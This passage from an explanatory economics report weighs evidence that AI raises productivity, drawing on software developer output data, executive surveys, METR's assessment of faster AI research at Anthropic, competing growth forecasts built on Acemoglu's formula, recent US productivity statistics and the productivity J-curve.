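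Software makes this loss easier to measure, because developers leave a record at each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's data on when each developer first adopted an AI tool, and matched that person to someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

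The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that complete a whole task unattended. The number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents added and 180% with all three. The increase was much smaller in the later stages of the work.

| Measure of output | Level with all three types of tool (1 = without AI) |
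|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of the software that people can install, so it comes closest to a finished product. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and approve the changes. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 12. If AI helps the team write 20, it can still approve only 12, so output rises by 20%.

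In practice, people can adjust a little, for instance by reviewing obvious changes quickly. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much a gain at one stage raises output at the next, if human effort there stays the same:

*G* = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *A* is the factor by which AI multiplies output at the earlier stage, and θ is how strongly the next stage depends on that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. A value of 1 or more would mean that enough code could compensate for any shortage of reviewers. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

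A modest improvement in review or release management could therefore raise final output more than a large improvement in writing code. The gap between commits and releases could shrink quickly if AI became reliable enough to approve its own changes.

Bottlenecks may not explain the whole drop, because some of the 17-fold increase in lines may be code that nobody needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the lines of code its engineers produced per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

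Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they were starting a large project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were becoming more active before adoption, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. But they had no direct measure of quality, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and by less in Google's Play Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these marketplaces or in SourceForge, the fourth the study examined. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

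### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover many more industries, but rely on managers' judgement. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. The executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of an hour and a half a week.

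Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, mostly in late 2025, and got a somewhat more positive answer. On average, the executives believed AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% that year. But their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in sectors such as manufacturing.

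Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements, which is plausible for a new product that has yet to sell. But the executives may have been too optimistic, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, since a firm that cuts its costs and prices can produce more without earning more.

### Faster research at an AI company

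The largest reported effect inside a single organisation comes from Anthropic, whose staff can use its models before anyone else. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

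The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

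Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The finding is also based on scores on tasks with clear answers, which may rise faster than the models' usefulness in ordinary work.

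Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because the computing power they need to test ideas is also a bottleneck. If labour and computing power matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas become harder to find, and calls the figure very uncertain.

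METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how close any of them is to slowing the work.

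## What do the studies imply for forecasts of economic growth?

To turn these results into a growth forecast, an economist needs to know how much AI saves on a task, how much of the economy's work consists of such tasks, and how often firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, combined existing estimates of all three and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Others using the same method with different inputs have estimated gains more than ten times as large.

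### Acemoglu's formula

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If road haulage made up 2% of GDP and its costs fell by 10%, the economy would gain 0.2%. Applied to AI, the rule is:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

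Acemoglu first circulated the estimate in 2024, using studies of AI tools from 2023 and earlier. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that exposed tasks, on which AI could save a worker substantial time, account for about 20% of GDP. Firms would not find AI profitable for all of these tasks, so Acemoglu multiplied the 20% by 23%, the profitable share from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues. The result is 4.6% of GDP.

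For the saving, Acemoglu averaged the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from the call-centre study, which gives 27%. This is a saving in labour, and labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The gain over ten years is therefore:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

An economy that would otherwise have grown from 100 to 120 over the decade would reach about 120.8.

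The result depends heavily on the estimate that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of exposed tasks. If they found it profitable for all of them, the same calculation would give 2.9%, or 4.3% if the labour saving were also 40%. Both figures are illustrations, but they show how much a forecast can change without new evidence about what AI does to a task.

Averaging 40% and 14% also mixes two kinds of percentage. The 40% is a cut in time, equivalent to 67% more output per hour, and the 14% is a rise in output. Converting both to logarithms, the usual way to make such changes comparable, gives an average of 0.32 instead of 0.27 and a ten-year gain of about 0.79%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tasks firms will automate.

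### What each study can supply

The writing experiment provides an estimate of the cost saving from AI, but it cannot show how much of the economy's work resembles a short writing assignment, or how often an employer could use the text without checking it. Five minutes of fact-checking per text would have reduced the saving from 40% to 22%, and Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to about 0.44%. The formula also leaves out the better grades that AI users received, because nobody has estimated what those grades are worth.

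The consulting experiment shows why a forecaster should not apply one saving to every exposed task. Suppose AI saves a consultant 25% of the time on all tasks, but a fifth of them lie outside the jagged frontier, where AI leads to 19 more wrong answers per 100. If each extra error wastes as much time as five tasks take, then for every 100 tasks outside the frontier, AI saves the time of 25 tasks but its errors waste the time of 95. The average saving across all the consultant's work falls from 25% to 6%. The 25% and the 19 come from the experiment, but the share of tasks outside the frontier and the time lost per error are invented, and no study has measured either for consulting as a whole.

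Acemoglu makes a similar adjustment for hard-to-learn tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Early experiments mostly tested easier tasks. Assuming smaller savings on the hard ones lowers the ten-year estimate to less than 0.53%.

METR's first trial gives reason to doubt self-reported time savings and the assumption that people use AI only where it saves them time. But the trial measured its 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025, so forecasters should not apply that figure to programming in late 2026. METR's second experiment did not produce a reliable figure to replace it.

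The Danish study's finding of no effect on pay or hours fits a small effect on productivity, but it also fits a larger one that takes years to appear. Workers' reports give some idea of the scale. Suppose everyone in the 11 exposed occupations saved the reported average of 2.8% of working time. Assume also that these occupations account for 20% of the economy's hours. The saving would then be:

0.028 × 0.20 = 0.0056, or 0.56% of all hours

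Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so that would raise TFP by about 0.3% if workers used all the saved time productively. This is nearly half the gain Acemoglu predicts over ten years, reached within two years of ChatGPT's release, and it leaves out every other occupation. If these figures are roughly right, Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, but METR's trial is a reason to be cautious about the workers' reports.

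### The higher forecasts

In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast that AI would start to measurably affect US GDP in 2027 and add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. Weak productivity growth before 2027 would therefore not contradict their forecast. They estimated that AI could ultimately automate about 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies. This is not much more than Acemoglu's 20%, so most of the disagreement must be about how many of these tasks firms will automate and how much they will save.

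Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

That is about 0.68 percentage points a year. The four numbers are the exposed share, the profitable share, the labour saving and labour's share of costs. Their best argument is about the profitable share. The 23% was the profitable share at one moment, and computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. If that continued, Svanberg and colleagues' own projections would put the share at around 50% within a decade.

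The 60% figure is less convincing because it comes from a study of the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks, and it is three times the estimate Acemoglu used. The 40% saving is based partly on the experiment in which programmers wrote a basic web server. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for each input, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

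They also compare AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital technology wave in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. These comparisons include the effects of reorganisation and new products, which the formula leaves out. But they assume that AI is in the same class as electricity, which is part of what forecasters have to establish.

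*Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 OECD paper, also accounts for likely adoption rates and purchases between industries. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour. The second range is higher because firms also invest in more equipment when productivity rises.

Anthropic published a much larger estimate in November 2025, based on 100,000 conversations with its Claude models. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, about 90 minutes on average, and how long it took with AI, which gave an average saving of 80%. Anthropic weighted the tasks by their share of working time and wages and calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and 1.1 to TFP growth, if the whole economy adopted models of that generation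 within ten years. The company calls this an exercise and not a prediction, partly because it expects models to keep improving.

Someone who saves 80% of the time on a task works five times as fast, a gain of 1.6 in logarithms. For the total gain to reach 0.18 over ten years, the tasks in the calculation would have to make up about 11% of paid work (0.18/1.6 ≈ 0.11). That share is a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6%, while the gain per task is about six times his. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from the 80% time saving.

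The transcripts do not include the time people spend checking or redoing the work after the conversation. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks and found a rank correlation with the true times of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for developers' own estimates. Claude can therefore roughly tell long tasks from short ones, but METR's developers could too, and they still misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

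A follow-up by Anthropic (2026) adjusted the original estimate of 1.8 points, using a million conversations and a similar number of records from businesses that build Claude into their own software. Allowing for tasks that Claude failed lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2. Allowing for bottlenecks as well, such as the classroom hours that remain when a teacher plans lessons faster, lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If workers could instead shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the original estimate would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6.

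Anthropic's decision to count only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations affects the estimate more than any of these choices. Including tasks with as few as 15 appearances would have raised it to about 5 points a year. AI could have a large effect on rare tasks, but a handful of conversations is poor evidence that it speeds up all work of that kind.

Two of the newest forecasts are based on investment data and a survey of executives rather than on tasks. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and a co-author extrapolate from investment in software, data and research. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity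 at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect so far.

| Forecast | What AI adds to | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth | Less than 0.07 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | TFP growth | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | US GDP growth | 0.4 by 2034 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity at executives' own firms | About 0.5 for three years |
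| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth | 0.68 |
| MS2Discovery on Haskel | US labour productivity growth | Up to 1 |
| Anthropic, after both reductions | US labour productivity growth | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Anthropic, original estimate | US labour productivity growth | 1.8 |

Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Over ten years, that would raise output per hour by 28% instead of 16%. Furman does not expect the 10% annual growth that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

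### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing work but leaves out the value of new tasks and products, and what firms gain by reorganising around AI. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, will have negative social value, though they may still count towards GDP. The Danish evidence suggests another reason for caution about counting new tasks as gains. Some of the new AI-related work there produced content, but some of it, such as checking output and integrating the tools, is largely needed just to use the technology.

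The estimate of the exposed share is also out of date. Eloundou and colleagues assessed 2023 language models, while 2026 agents can complete many whole tasks unattended. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier work, although the new figure pools several samples. Fixing the share at 20% for a decade now looks too cautious, although use does not guarantee a saving.

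The gains from cheaper AI are also limited if the share of work it can do stays fixed. Suppose tasks that make up 20% of all costs became free, but each unit of output still required the same amount of every other task. The same resources would then produce 25% more, which is growth of about 2.3% a year if spread over ten years. Forecasts of much faster growth therefore depend on AI taking over a far larger share of work or speeding up invention.

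Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why invention matters for growth. A technology like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. A technology like the microscope can have a longer-lasting effect because it helps people discover other things. Most of the forecasts above treat AI like the light bulb, including Aghion and Bunel's, which explicitly leaves out the production of ideas.

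Acemoglu left faster science out of his forecast because large advances seemed unlikely within ten years. Of his omissions, this one now looks least justified, since METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. But AI companies can test many ideas on a computer, which other industries often cannot do. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials, which laboratories must still make and test. Faster science could make the low forecasts badly wrong, but its effect on output by the early 2030s depends on how quickly firms can turn discoveries into products.

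### The official figures

US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months. In manufacturing the annualised rate was only 0.3%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, but over the full year productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947 and is about twice the rate of 2008 to 2017.

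Most economists who have looked for AI's contribution to productivity growth consider it small. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour, both of which can raise output per hour without raising TFP.

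Furman told Feng that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Even if all of that came after ChatGPT's release, it is less than 0.15 points a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. He calculated that TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026.

Lichtenberg (March 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. These findings are compatible, because a 30% gain on 1% of the economy's work would add only 0.3% to total output, and differences between industries could easily hide that.

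The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, which includes software. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An early effect should appear in this sector, given how much programmers use AI. However, Carollo and colleagues note that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth may come from selling AI rather than from using it to work faster.

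### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve could explain why a large benefit might not yet be visible. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in 2021 that firms adopting a major new technology first spend time on training, new procedures and redesigned jobs. Official statistics count these hours as input but mostly do not count the results as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units, then assigns five of them to work out how to use AI. Output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops by 5%. If the new methods later let the full staff produce 110, measured productivity is 10% higher than at the start.

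Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a similar reason. Aghion and Bunel recount that early electrified plants kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central rotating shaft. Productivity rose substantially only from the 1910s, when each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work.

Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the low part of the J-curve in Denmark, where employers were investing in training, integration and oversight without any visible effect on pay or hours. Furman divides firms into three groups: some have become less productive because they hired people to explore AI, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have learned how to gain substantially from it. By this account, delayed adoption is enough to explain why many firms show no gain, without a J-curve.

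Almost any disappointing figure is consistent with the hypothesis unless its supporters say when the gains should arrive. Hidden investment also cannot offset a growing benefit for long. If AI raised output per hour spent on production by an extra 1% each year, firms would have to move another 1% of all working hours into reorganisation every year to keep the gain out of the statistics. By the tenth year, about a tenth of all work would go into reorganisation, which surveys of firms would easily detect.

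If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised early and have since cut back their spending on training and integration should be more productive than similar firms that did not adopt AI. If they are not, the missing gains probably never existed. Aghion and Bunel compare AI with electricity and count a lag of about 30 years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so the effect should appear during the second half of the 2020s.
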